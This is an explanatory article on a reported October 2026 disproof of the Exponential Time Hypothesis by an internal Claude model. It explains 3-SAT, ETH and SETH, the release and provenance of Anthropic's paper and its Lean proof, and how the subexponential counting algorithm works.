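# Anthropic's Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by a Claude Model (October 2026)

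## What a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has to show

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model, used for research and not released, had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a 1999 conjecture about how long a computer must take to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the work of an internal Claude model, gave a second disproof hours later.

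### 3-SAT and #3-SAT

A Boolean variable is either true or false. A clause joins variables or their negations with "or", so it is true if at least one of its parts is true. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause has at most three parts. An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a given formula has a satisfying assignment. k-SAT is the same problem with at most k parts per clause. Counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula is a separate problem, #3-SAT (read "sharp 3-SAT").

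Take the formula

(x or y or w) and (not x or z or u).

The formula has five variables and therefore 2^5 = 32 assignments. We can count the satisfying ones by splitting on x. If x is true, the first clause is true, and the second needs z or u to be true, which holds for three of their four combinations. Since y and w can take any of four combinations, this gives 3 × 4 = 12 satisfying assignments. If x is false, the second clause is true and the first needs y or w to be true, which gives another 12. The answer to #3-SAT is therefore 24, and the answer to 3-SAT is yes.

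An algorithm that counts a formula's satisfying assignments also decides whether the formula is satisfiable, since it is satisfiable exactly when the count is above zero. Counting seems to be much harder than deciding. With two parts per clause, deciding takes only polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length). For counting in the same case, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) derives a nearly exponential lower bound from an older conjecture that the new algorithms do not refute. Both disproofs of October 2026 solve the counting problem, which is more than a disproof requires.

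### Exponential and subexponential time

The obvious algorithm for 3-SAT tries all assignments. With n variables there are 2^n of them, so each added variable doubles the work. A better algorithm might take 2^(cn) steps for some constant c below 1. With c = 1/2, for example, a computer can handle twice as many variables in the same time. The running time still grows exponentially, though, doubling with every 1/c added variables.

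An algorithm runs in subexponential time, written 2^o(n), if it takes 2^f(n) steps and the ratio f(n)/n tends to zero as n grows. A simple example is f(n) = n/log₂ n. In the table, the running time 2^(n/log₂ n) appears between a polynomial and two exponentials.

| Variables n | n^3 | 2^(n/log₂ n) | 2^(0.386n) | 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.7 × 10^7 | 4.3 × 10^9 | 5.6 × 10^29 | 1.2 × 10^77 |
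| 1,024 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 6.7 × 10^30 | about 10^119 | about 10^308 |
| 65,536 | 2.8 × 10^14 | about 10^1,233 | about 10^7,615 | about 10^19,728 |

In the subexponential column, the exponent is an eighth of n in the first row, a tenth in the second and a sixteenth in the third. It eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n, but this can happen only at very large n. For example, 2^(10n/log₂ n) is also subexponential, but it is larger than 2^(0.386n) until n passes roughly 63 million. Majdoddin (2026) writes in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that a 2^o(n) bound refutes a hypothesis about running time as n grows without bound and gives no information about any particular input size.

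### The hypothesis and its stronger form

The conjecture comes from Impagliazzo and Paturi's *Complexity of k-SAT* (1999). For each k, they define s_k as the infimum of all δ for which some algorithm solves k-SAT in O(2^(δn)) time. Algorithms can have exponents arbitrarily close to s_k, even if none reaches it. ETH is the conjecture that s_k > 0 for every k ≥ 3. For 3-SAT, this means there is a single constant c > 0 such that every algorithm, known or unknown, needs at least 2^(cn) time.

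To refute the original ETH, it is enough to show that for each c > 0 some algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn), up to a polynomial factor in the length of the formula. The algorithm may be different for each c, with no known way to combine them into one. Textbooks often paraphrase ETH as "3-SAT has no subexponential algorithm", which is a slightly different claim. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, calls this version uniform ETH and distinguishes it from the original, while Temper (2025), in *Hardness and The Exponential Time Hypothesis*, treats the two as equivalent. Refuting uniform ETH requires a single algorithm whose exponent is below cn for every c > 0 once n is large enough, and such an algorithm also refutes the original ETH.

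The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1-ε)n). Under SETH, the numbers s_k above tend to 1 as k grows, so no fixed saving in the exponent over exhaustive search is possible for every k.

The quickest way to show that SETH implies ETH is to assume that ETH is false and derive that SETH is false. If ETH is false, then for every δ > 0 some algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(δn). To apply such an algorithm to a k-SAT formula, one can split its long clauses into short ones by adding new variables. For instance, (a or b or c or d) becomes (a or b or t) and (not t or c or d), which can be satisfied together with the rest of the formula exactly when the original clause can. Splitting a clause with k literals adds k - 3 new variables. But a k-SAT formula on n variables can have on the order of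 n^k clauses, and then the new variables far outnumber the original ones and the time saving is lost.

The sparsification lemma, due to Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane, solves this problem. For any ε > 0, it turns a k-SAT formula into at most 2^(εn) formulas on the same variables, each with at most Kn clauses, where K depends only on k and ε. The original formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the new ones is. After the cutting step, each new formula has at most Cn variables, with C = 1 + (k - 3)K. Running the 3-SAT algorithm for δ = ε/C on each formula takes 2^(εn) steps, so the total is at most 2^(2εn), up to polynomial factors. Since ε was arbitrary, s_k = 0 for every k, so s_k does not tend to 1 as k grows.

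Calabro, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2006) proved in *The Complexity of Unique k-SAT* that fast randomized algorithms for 3-SAT would give fast randomized algorithms for k-SAT for every k, even if the 3-SAT algorithms work only on formulas with at most one satisfying assignment. A disproof of ETH also disproves SETH.

### Forty years of faster algorithms

Why did anyone believe ETH? Much of the evidence was the record of attempts to do better than 2^n.

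The oldest attempts at a faster 3-SAT algorithm use branching. If an assignment satisfies the clause (a or b or c), then either a is true, or a is false and b is true, or both are false and c is true. These cases fix one, two and three variables respectively, so the running time T(n) satisfies T(n) ≤ T(n-1) + T(n-2) + T(n-3), apart from polynomial terms, and grows at most like 1.84^n. In 1985 Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer improved the branching, which reduced the bound to T(n-1) + T(n-2). This is the Fibonacci recurrence, which grows like the golden ratio to the power n, or about 1.618^n = 2^(0.694n).

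*Some Improved SAT Algorithms* (Vassilevska Williams and Williams, 2024) gives a short analysis of Uwe Schöning's 1999 random walk algorithm. The algorithm starts from a random assignment. As long as some clause is false, it picks a false clause, chooses one of the clause's three variables at random and flips its value. At least one of the three variables must differ from its value in a fixed satisfying assignment, so each flip moves closer to that assignment with probability at least 1/3. If the starting point differs from the satisfying assignment in t variables, a walk of 3n steps reaches it with probability at least about (1/2)^t. Averaged over all starting points, this probability is about (3/4)^n. So about (4/3)^n fresh starts find a satisfying assignment with high probability if there is one, and the running time is about 2^(0.415n).

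Kazuo Iwama and Suguru Tamaki then lowered the exponent to 0.404. The best bound in the lecture notes *fine-grained complexity theory* is 1.3071^n, or about 2^(0.386n). It comes from Timon Hertli's sharper analysis, published in 2014, of a randomized algorithm by Paturi, Pavel Pudlák, Michael Saks and Zane. The algorithm sets the variables one at a time in random order and guesses a value only when the clauses do not already force one.

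The constant in the exponent fell by 0.306 with the first of these advances and by 0.279 with Schöning's, but by only 0.029 over the following fifteen years. Temper takes this slowdown as a sign that there is some bound on how fast anyone can solve 3-SAT, and gives it as the motivation for ETH. Results for longer clauses also suggested a limit. The known methods solve k-SAT in time 2^(n - n/O(k)), so their saving shrinks towards zero as k grows, and SETH is the conjecture that this is true of every algorithm.

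Another argument for the hypothesis was that its failure would affect many other problems. Impagliazzo and Paturi (2013) recall in *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability* that a subexponential algorithm for k-SAT would give subexponential algorithms for every problem in SNP, a broad class of problems that share a certain logical form. Many people had worked on these problems separately, and it seemed unlikely that all of them were easier than they looked.

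None of this proved the hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Paturi chose the word "hypothesis" over "conjecture" because they were "agnostic about whether it is actually true". Their caution was sound, because a slowdown among a handful of search methods, though good evidence about those methods, is rather weak evidence about algorithms of other designs.

### The test

A disproof has to supply one algorithm that is correct on every 3-SAT formula and a proof that it runs in 2^o(n) time, where n is the number of variables.

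A disproof has to cover every formula, so good performance in practice doesn't count as evidence. Programs called SAT solvers routinely solve very large formulas from industry, but ETH concerns only the worst case, and Vassilevska Williams and Williams note that some practical instances still take these programs exponential time. It also matters that the running time is measured in n, the number of variables. A formula on n variables can have on the order of n^3 different clauses, so a running time that is subexponential in the formula's length could still be far above 2^n. Sparsification also solves this problem, because it reduces the general case to formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to n.

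Some authors state ETH for deterministic algorithms and others for randomized ones. A disproof that uses a deterministic algorithm, as Anthropic's does, refutes both forms. Nobody has to run the algorithm, and it need not be faster than earlier algorithms on any formula small enough to fit in a computer.

A family of algorithms, one for each c > 0, would be enough to disprove the original ETH. The simplified proof that Shiva Kintali posted on the day of OpenAI's announcement gives such a family, according to its abstract, which Cook (2026) reproduces in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved the stronger statement. According to Brunner and colleagues, both algorithms run in time 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)). The factor log log n/√(log n) tends to zero, as the test requires, but very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, it equals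 1 at n = 2^16, 1/2 at n = 2^256, and 1/16 at n = 2^65,536.

### Why P versus NP stays open

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are equal. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so an algorithm can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore prove that P = NP.

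ETH was a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. If 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), it needs more than polynomial time, so a proof of ETH would also have proved P ≠ NP. Disproving ETH leaves open whether P = NP, because a running time can be subexponential and still exceed every polynomial. A polynomial n^d equals 2^(d log₂ n), so P = NP would require an exponent that grows no faster than the logarithm of n. At n = 65,536, n^3 is 2^48, while the subexponential function in the table is 2^4,096. The exponent in the new algorithms is larger still, and for large n it exceeds n^0.99.

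The disproof also does not make every problem in NP solvable in subexponential time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), explains that translating a problem into 3-SAT can increase the number of variables. If a problem with N unknowns becomes a formula with N^2 variables, a running time of 2^o(N^2) may be no better than trying all 2^N possibilities. To bring every problem in NP down to subexponential time this way, the exponent for 3-SAT would have to grow more slowly than n^c for every c > 0, and Fortnow considers the new bound nowhere close to that. Researchers had also derived hundreds of other lower bounds from ETH, and the disproof removes the support for these bounds but does not show that they are false.

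### Lean

Since the test requires a proof, someone or something has to check it. Both companies used Lean, a programming language with a built-in checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated definitions and axioms. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in such a language, including the steps a mathematician would leave to the reader. The result can be very long. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, while the Lean version in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), which Claude wrote in 11 days, has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A reader doesn't have to go through all those lines, but does have to read the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in Lean, and the definitions it uses. For a disproof of ETH, these include the definitions of a 3-SAT formula, a computation step and 2^o(n). The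 checker guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a human reader has to judge whether that statement matches the theorem in the paper.

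## What Anthropic released, and when

Anthropic published its disproof as a paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, together with a proof in Lean. Both are in the "eth" folder of formal-math, a public Anthropic repository on GitHub, along with a README that explains the other files. Anthropic also posted the paper on Hexagon, a preprint site, where work can appear before a journal has reviewed it. The Hexagon entry includes a three-sentence provenance statement, which explains where the result came from.

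### The theorem

The algorithm in Anthropic's abstract is deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices. It always returns the exact number of satisfying assignments, whereas Schöning's random walk can miss a satisfying assignment by chance.

The main theorem is more general than the paper's title. Majdoddin restates it as two bounds on the running time for formulas with at most k parts per clause. The first depends on the number of clauses m, the second on the number of variables n:

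2^O(km/√(log m)) and 2^O(k²n log log n/√(log n)).

For 3-SAT, k is 3, so the factors k and k² are constants that the O absorbs. The second bound then becomes the running time given earlier, 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)), and this is the bound that refutes ETH.

The first bound is better for formulas with few clauses. With five clauses per variable, for example, the exponent is proportional to n/√(log n), without the factor log log n. For formulas with many clauses, the second bound relies on sparsification. To keep the number of sparser formulas subexponential, the algorithm has to allow more clauses per variable as n grows. Majdoddin shows that the factor log log n is the logarithm of this number of clauses per variable, so it comes from covering formulas of every density.

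Because the theorem holds for every k, it also refutes SETH directly, without the argument that derives the failure of SETH from the failure of ETH. For any fixed k, the exponent in the second bound becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows.

None of this helps anyone solve a formula in practice. Majdoddin reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both state in their papers that their algorithms are not meant to be run. Anthropic notes in its paper that the first bound beats exhaustive search only when log m > 8000. If the logarithm is base 2, that means more than 2^8000 clauses, or about 10^2408, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms.

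The Hexagon entry lists 92 references. Some are standard for a paper on satisfiability, such as Stephen Cook's 1971 paper on theorem-proving procedures, which founded the theory of NP-completeness. Others are about tensor networks, which represent large sums of products as graphs, because the algorithm turns the counting problem into the evaluation of such a network. Several are about the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that complexity theorists rarely use.

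### The README and the Lean files

To know what Lean checked, a reader has to start with the file that holds the formal statement. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes several passages about this file from the README and the paper. In the README, Anthropic warns that no machine checks whether the file matches the paper, and explains that the file "is kept short so that a reader can check this". In Appendix E of the paper, Anthropic acknowledges that, at the time of writing, it knew of no person who had checked this.

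AI models wrote the Lean proof, and other instances of the same models reviewed it. AI models also compared it with the proof in the paper. Novaknown treats this as the main weakness of the release. The objection has some force for the comparison, since copies of one model may well miss the same errors, but much less for the steps of the proof, which Lean's checker accepts or rejects regardless of who wrote them.

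### Hexagon's labels and the credit to Claude

The Hexagon entry has two labels, "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". The second presumably means that people understood only parts of the argument when Anthropic posted the paper.

Anthropic reported more human checking for an earlier result. In August 2026, when the Riemann hypothesis was still open, an unreleased research version of Claude raised the lower bound on the fraction of zeros of the Riemann zeta function that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two mathematicians at Anthropic studied and validated that paper, and the company published a short note on the proof for experts. The Hexagon entry for the 3-SAT paper mentions no such validation. The label means that on the day of release, the case for the theorem depended more on Lean than on any human reader. It is not evidence against the theorem,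 because a proof can be correct without anyone understanding all of it.

The documents credit the result slightly differently. Hexagon lists Anthropic as the contributor, and the entry's metadata also list the company as the author. The abstract attributes the discovery to "an internal research Claude model". Claude is the paper's only named author, according to *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网. The Hexagon entry names no Anthropic researchers, although the provenance statement mentions that some worked on the paper.

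### The provenance statement

Anthropic said in its statement that an internal Claude research model found "the core algorithm" on 16 October, "with 14M output tokens and no human input".

The claim covers only the "core algorithm", meaning the central idea and presumably enough of the argument to show that it gives subexponential time. The bound that Claude reached on 16 October may therefore have been weaker than the published one, and the Lean proof may have come later. Neither would matter for ETH, since any subexponential bound refutes it.

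Anthropic does not give the model's name or version. It has not released the model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. They can still check the algorithm, because its correctness doesn't depend on how Claude found it.

Output tokens are the units of text that a model writes, including its reasoning. A token is typically about three quarters of an English word, so 14 million tokens are roughly 10 million words, or about a hundred long novels. Most of this must have been reasoning and failed attempts. The figure excludes text the model read, such as papers or the output of programs, and it doesn't show how long the work took. A single copy of a model writing 100 tokens per second would need about 39 hours, while many copies working in parallel would need much less. Anthropic gives the date the model found the algorithm but not the date it started.

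The phrase "no human input" is the hardest to interpret. It most naturally means that once the model was at work, nobody gave it mathematical ideas, corrected its mistakes or told it which approach to pursue. It can't cover the whole process, because someone had to start the model or build the system that started it. Even so, the claim is strong, because it implies that the central idea of the disproof came from the model.

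However, Anthropic doesn't disclose who chose the problem or what the prompt said. A person may have picked ETH, or the model may have worked through a long list of open problems. The prompt matters because its wording could have given away part of the answer. Before October, researchers did not know whether ETH was true, so asking the model for a subexponential algorithm, rather than asking it to settle the hypothesis, would have steered it toward a disproof. The prompt might also have suggested a technique, which would be hard to describe as "no human input".

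Anthropic also did not disclose how many attempts it made. The 14 million tokens may be the total for all its work on ETH, or only for the run that succeeded. If Anthropic had run the model a hundred times at that length and only one run had worked, the total would be 1.4 billion tokens, and the sentence in the provenance statement would still be accurate. The proof would be just as good, but the model would look much less reliable. Any failed attempts at other problems would also make the model look less reliable.

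Anthropic has disclosed more about other results. For the August result on the zeta function, it named the person who prompted Claude, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician. He asked the model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner asked it to try again. In the second session, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each take on part of a task. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, more than twice as many as the ETH work.

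According to that account, Sumner supplied the problem and decided to continue after a failure, while Claude supplied the mathematics. Readers can't separate the human and model contributions this way from the ETH statement. For example, if someone at Anthropic had told the model to keep going after an unsuccessful first session, it is unclear from the statement whether the company would have counted that as human input.

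Anthropic also published *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, with verbatim excerpts from Claude's reasoning and a timeline of the run, which began on 7 August. A similar record for the 3-SAT algorithm would show how the model arrived at its approach, and perhaps how many others it abandoned first.

In the second sentence of the provenance statement, Anthropic writes that its researchers "worked with Claude to improve the presentation", which resulted in the paper. People contributed only after the model had found the core algorithm and, by this account, only to the exposition. Exposition is not always easy to separate from mathematical content, because rewriting a proof so that others can follow it often exposes gaps or leads to a simpler argument. The statement gives no details of what changed between 16 October and the published version.

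In the third sentence, Anthropic acknowledges that an internal model at OpenAI "claims to have proven a similar result" and describes the two discoveries as independent and concurrent.

### From 16 to 27 October

The release came ten days after the discovery. The Hexagon entry is dated 27 October 2026, while most reports give 26 October. Both dates are correct because Hexagon's record uses UTC. Its timestamp is 05:12:41 UTC on 27 October, which was 22:12 on 26 October in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

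By then OpenAI's result had been public for hours. In his post of 28 October on Computational Complexity, Fortnow writes that Anthropic released its paper "later", and he links to a post on X in which Bernardo Subercaseaux points out a consequence of the refutation for Turing machines. The X post's ID number encodes when it was posted, 23:43 UTC on 26 October (16:43 in California), about five and a half hours before the time on the Hexagon entry. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted about his company's result more than four hours after Subercaseaux. 凤凰网 also reports that Anthropic's paper followed an announcement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

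Anthropic released the paper no later than the time shown on Hexagon, and may have put it on GitHub earlier. The Hexagon entry has only one version, so it can't be used to confirm that Claude found the algorithm on 16 October. Anthropic gives that date in the provenance statement without supporting evidence. The date is plausible because the company had a full paper and a Lean proof ready within hours of OpenAI's announcement, but this is weaker evidence than it would have been a few years ago, since models can now write both quickly.

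The provenance statement gives no reason for publishing that evening. Its sentence about OpenAI shows that Anthropic knew of the rival result when it finished the text, and the timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted or hastened the release. The lack of a human check on the formal statement is also consistent with a hurried release. But Anthropic may already have planned to publish that week and added the sentence about OpenAI at the end.

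## How Claude's algorithm works

Claude's algorithm counts a formula's satisfying assignments rather than searching for one. It writes the count as a sum over all settings of a set of bits. There are usually more bits than variables in the formula, so adding up the terms one by one would be slower than exhaustive search. The algorithm then works in rounds, each of which replaces a sum over S bits with many sums over about 0.71 × S bits each. It can run about log log n rounds on a formula with n variables, after which the number of bits in each sum is a fraction of n that approaches zero as n grows.

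### The count as a sum of products

Extend the earlier example by a third clause:

(x or y or w) and (not x or z or u) and (not y or not z or v).

The variables x, y and z each occur in two clauses, while w, u and v occur in only one. Suppose x and y already have values. If both are false, w must be true to satisfy the first clause; otherwise w can have either value. Let A(x,y) be the number of suitable values of w, which is 1 if x and y are both false and 2 otherwise. Similarly, B(x,z) counts the suitable values of u and is 1 only if x is true and z is false, and C(y,z) counts those of v and is 1 only if y and z are both true. The number of satisfying assignments is then the sum of A(x,y) × B(x,z) × C(y,z) over all values of x, y and z. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the terms are:

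| x y z | A(x,y) | B(x,z) | C(y,z) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 1 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 1 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 0 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 0 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The total is 40. This is correct, because each clause excludes 8 of the 64 assignments and no assignment violates two clauses at once.

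The tables A, B and C can be drawn as the nodes of a triangle. The edge between A and B represents the bit x, and the other two edges represent y and z. This kind of drawing is called a tensor network, in which each node is a table of numbers and each edge is an index that two tables share. Contracting the network means computing the sum.

The algorithm works with a larger network of the same kind, which Majdoddin calls the clique sum. It has K nodes, with an edge between every two that carries a string of λ bits. Each node holds an arbitrary table with one number for every combination of strings on its K - 1 edges. The task is to multiply the K table entries for each setting of all the strings and add up the products. The triangle is the case K = 3 and λ = 1.

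A clique sum has S = λK(K - 1)/2 edge bits, so direct evaluation adds 2^S products. If an algorithm takes 2^(eS) steps, e is its exponent per edge bit. Direct evaluation has e = 1. ETH is false if some algorithm's e tends to zero as K grows and formulas can be turned into clique sums without using too many bits.

### From a formula to a clique sum

The translation gives every occurrence of a variable its own copy and adds tests that the copies agree. A variable that occurs d times needs d - 1 tests, each comparing one occurrence with the next. A 3-SAT formula with m clauses, in which n variables occur, therefore needs 3m - n tests. The example needs 9 - 6 = 3 tests, one for each edge of the triangle.

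The algorithm divides the clauses into clusters, which become the nodes. Each cluster's table contains a 1 where the cluster's copies satisfy all its clauses and pass all tests inside it, and a 0 elsewhere. Each test between two clusters becomes a bit they share. Every satisfying assignment then contributes exactly 1 to the sum, and all other settings contribute 0.

Some pairs of clusters may share many bits and others none, whereas a clique sum has λ bits on every edge. The algorithm therefore merges the clusters into K larger groups to spread the shared bits more evenly. If there are many more clusters than groups, a random grouping spreads the bits almost evenly with high probability, so such a grouping exists. Anthropic uses 3K^8 clusters, which requires a formula with at least about K^9 clauses. At that size, even testing every grouping takes only about 2^(3K^8 log₂ K) steps, which is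 subexponential in m. The algorithm then adds unused bits to make up the remaining differences.

This translation makes the problem harder at first. With five clauses per variable, there are 14 tests per variable, so direct evaluation takes about 2^(14n) steps instead of 2^n. But 14 is a constant, and the rest of the algorithm can make e smaller than any positive constant, including 1/14.

### Why merging nodes is not enough

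The standard way to contract a network is to merge nodes. Merging two nodes means multiplying their tables and summing over the string on the edge between them. The result is a new table, indexed by the strings on the edges from the merged pair to other nodes. Each merge takes at least as many steps as the new table has entries.

Four nodes form a square, with a and a′ in the top row and b and b′ below them. An edge joins each of the six pairs, so S = 6λ. Merging a with a′ removes the edge between them and leaves four edges to the bottom row. The new table has 2^(4λ) entries, and e is at least 4/6. Merging the two nodes in a column instead gives the same number.

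Larger networks do only slightly better. Any order of merging produces, at some point, a group containing between a third and two thirds of the nodes. At least 2K²/9 of the network's roughly K²/2 edges lead out of that group, so its table has at least 2^(4S/9) entries. Therefore, no order of merging can bring e below about 4/9.

Merging rows sums over the horizontal edges and merging columns sums over the vertical ones, but the diagonal edges, a to b′ and a′ to b, remain either way. These cause the difficulty. In a g × g grid, only a fraction 2/(g + 1) of all edges lie within a row or column, so almost every edge in a large grid is diagonal.

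### The identity for two crossing diagonals

Each diagonal string has a copy at both ends. The copies are x (at a) and v (at b′) on the first diagonal, and y (at a′) and u (at b) on the second. The two diagonals contribute the factor [x = v][y = u], which is 1 if both equalities hold and 0 otherwise. The top row holds x and y and the bottom row holds v and u, so the rows have to share 2λ bits to check both equalities. The same is true of the columns, because the left column holds x and u and the right column holds y and v.

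Anthropic's identity replaces this factor with a sum of terms, each of which is cheaper for either the rows or the columns. The simplest version has strings of one bit. Let σ(1,1) = -1, and let σ be +1 for the other three pairs of bits. Then

2[x = v][y = u] = R + C,

where R = σ(x,y)σ(v,u) and C = σ(x,u)σ(v,y) if x + y + u + v is even, and R = C = 0 if it is odd. If the sum is odd, at least one of the equalities fails, so both sides are 0. The eight even cases are:

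| x y | v u | R | C | R + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 0 | 1 1 | -1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 1 | 1 0 | 1 | -1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 0 | 0 1 | 1 | -1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 | 0 0 | -1 | 1 | 0 |

For R, the rows need to share only one bit instead of two. The top row computes σ(x,y) and the bottom row computes σ(v,u) independently, and they have to agree only on whether x + y and v + u have the same parity. The same is true of the columns for C. Each term still needs two bits in the other direction.

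The signs come from multiplying complex numbers. If 0 stands for the number 1 and 1 stands for i, then σ(1,1) = -1 expresses i × i = -1. The identity works because the absolute value of a product of complex numbers is the product of their absolute values. Two larger number systems, the quaternions (with four basic units) and the octonions (with eight), have the same property. They give the same identity for strings of two and three bits, respectively, with parities taken bit by bit. Adolf Hurwitz proved in 1898 that no larger system has this property. Anthropic uses the octonion version, on blocks of three bits.

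The algorithm does not use complex numbers, although they are much simpler, because of the number of terms. A string of λ bits splits into t = λ/b blocks of b bits, and multiplying out the identity over all blocks gives 2^t terms, each with R in some blocks and C in the others. If the algorithm handled these terms separately for every pair of crossing diagonals, the number of terms would be exponential in S, and later rounds would not reduce it. The algorithm therefore adds up all terms with the same number i of C-blocks and treats each sum as one piece, which leaves only t + 1 pieces. But each piece covers many choices of which i blocks contain C, so the two sides must also share up to t more bits to specify the choice they are using.

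A piece then needs at most b(t - i) + 2bi + t bits between the rows and 2b(t - i) + bi + t between the columns. The sum is 3bt + 2t, compared with 4bt without the identity, a ratio of 3/4 + 1/(2b). For complex numbers (b = 1) the ratio is 5/4, so the identity increases the number of bits. For quaternions it is exactly 1, and for octonions it is 11/12. Without the extra t bits in each bound, the ratio would be 3/4. A sharper count, based on the ranks of matrices, lowers the ratio for octonions to about 0.90.

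### Where 1/√2 comes from

A ratio of 11/12 would be enough to refute ETH, but would give a weaker bound than the published one. In an appendix, Anthropic constructs a better identity from partitions. A partition of a number h is a way of writing h as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order, and p(h) is the number of partitions of h. For example, p(4) = 5, because the partitions of 4 are 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

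For strings of λ bits, h is the smallest integer ≥ 2 with p(h) ≥ 2^λ, so that h has enough partitions to label every string. The new identity expresses h! × [x = v][y = u] as a sum of 4h + 1 pieces A_s, with s running from -2h to 2h. For λ = 3, for instance, h is 6, since 6 has 11 partitions and 5 has only 7. The identity then has 25 pieces, and h! is 720.

The piece A_s needs about log₂ p(2h + s) bits between the rows and log₂ p(2h - s) bits between the columns. G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan showed that log p(h) grows in proportion to √h, so since log₂ p(h) is about λ, log₂ p(2h) is about √2 × λ. The middle piece, with s = 0, therefore needs about 1.41λ bits in either direction instead of 2λ. For other values of s, one direction needs more bits and the other fewer, about √(2 + s/h) × λ and √(2 - s/h) × λ. Their sum is largest at s = 0, where it is 2√2 × λ. Without the identity the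 sum is 4λ, so the identity multiplies the sum by 2√2/4 = 1/√2, or about 0.71. Majdoddin confirms this value, up to a term that grows only like log λ.

A better identity could not lower the factor below 1/2. The original expression needs 2λ bits between the rows, so if it is written as a sum of only a few pieces, at least one piece must need nearly 2λ bits. The two costs for that piece add up to at least about 2λ, which is half of 4λ.

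### One round of the recursion

To apply the identity to a clique sum with K = g² nodes, the algorithm places the nodes in a g × g grid. Any two rows and any two columns meet at four nodes, which form a rectangle with two crossing diagonals. There are about g⁴/4 rectangles, and every diagonal edge belongs to exactly one of them.

The algorithm applies the identity to every rectangle and multiplies out to get a signed sum of networks, one for each way of choosing one piece per rectangle. The algorithm then contracts each network separately, merging either each row or each column into a single node, whichever leaves fewer bits.

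Within one network, some rectangles may need fewer bits if rows are merged and others if columns are, but the algorithm can't merge both. The bits needed for the two directions add up to at most about 2√2 × λ per rectangle, so the direction that needs fewer bits overall averages at most half of that, or √2 × λ. Over g⁴/4 rectangles, this comes to at most about 0.354 × g⁴λ bits, which is about 0.71 times the roughly 0.5 × g⁴λ edge bits the grid had before merging. The vertical or horizontal edges left over after merging add only about g³λ/2 bits.

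There are (4h + 1)^(g⁴/4) networks. Since h grows only like λ², the logarithm of this number is proportional to g⁴ log λ, which is negligible compared with g⁴λ for long strings.

The merged network has g nodes, where g is the square root of K. Its edges may again carry unequal numbers of bits, so the algorithm collects the nodes into somewhat fewer groups, as it did with the clusters. The next round starts from the resulting clique sum, which has fewer nodes and much longer strings. When few enough nodes remain, the algorithm evaluates the sum directly.

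In the other direction, a method with exponent e for K nodes yields a method with exponent about e/√2 for somewhat more than K² nodes. Anthropic starts with 2^18 nodes and direct evaluation. Using the recursion as Majdoddin writes it out, one obtains:

| Rounds | Nodes K | Exponent per edge bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^18 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2^72 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2^186 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2^420 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 2^894 | 0.32 |
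| 5 | 2^1,848 | 0.23 |

The first round multiplies the exponent by 0.80 instead of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 because the groups are not perfectly even. Anthropic halves the allowance for unevenness each round, so the factor approaches 1/√2. A smaller allowance requires more nodes, so log₂ K more than doubles from each row to the next.

### The running time

After ℓ rounds, log₂ K is about 60 × 2^ℓ. For a formula with m clauses, K^9 can be at most m, so 540 × 2^ℓ ≤ log₂ m. This allows about log₂ log₂ m - 9 rounds.

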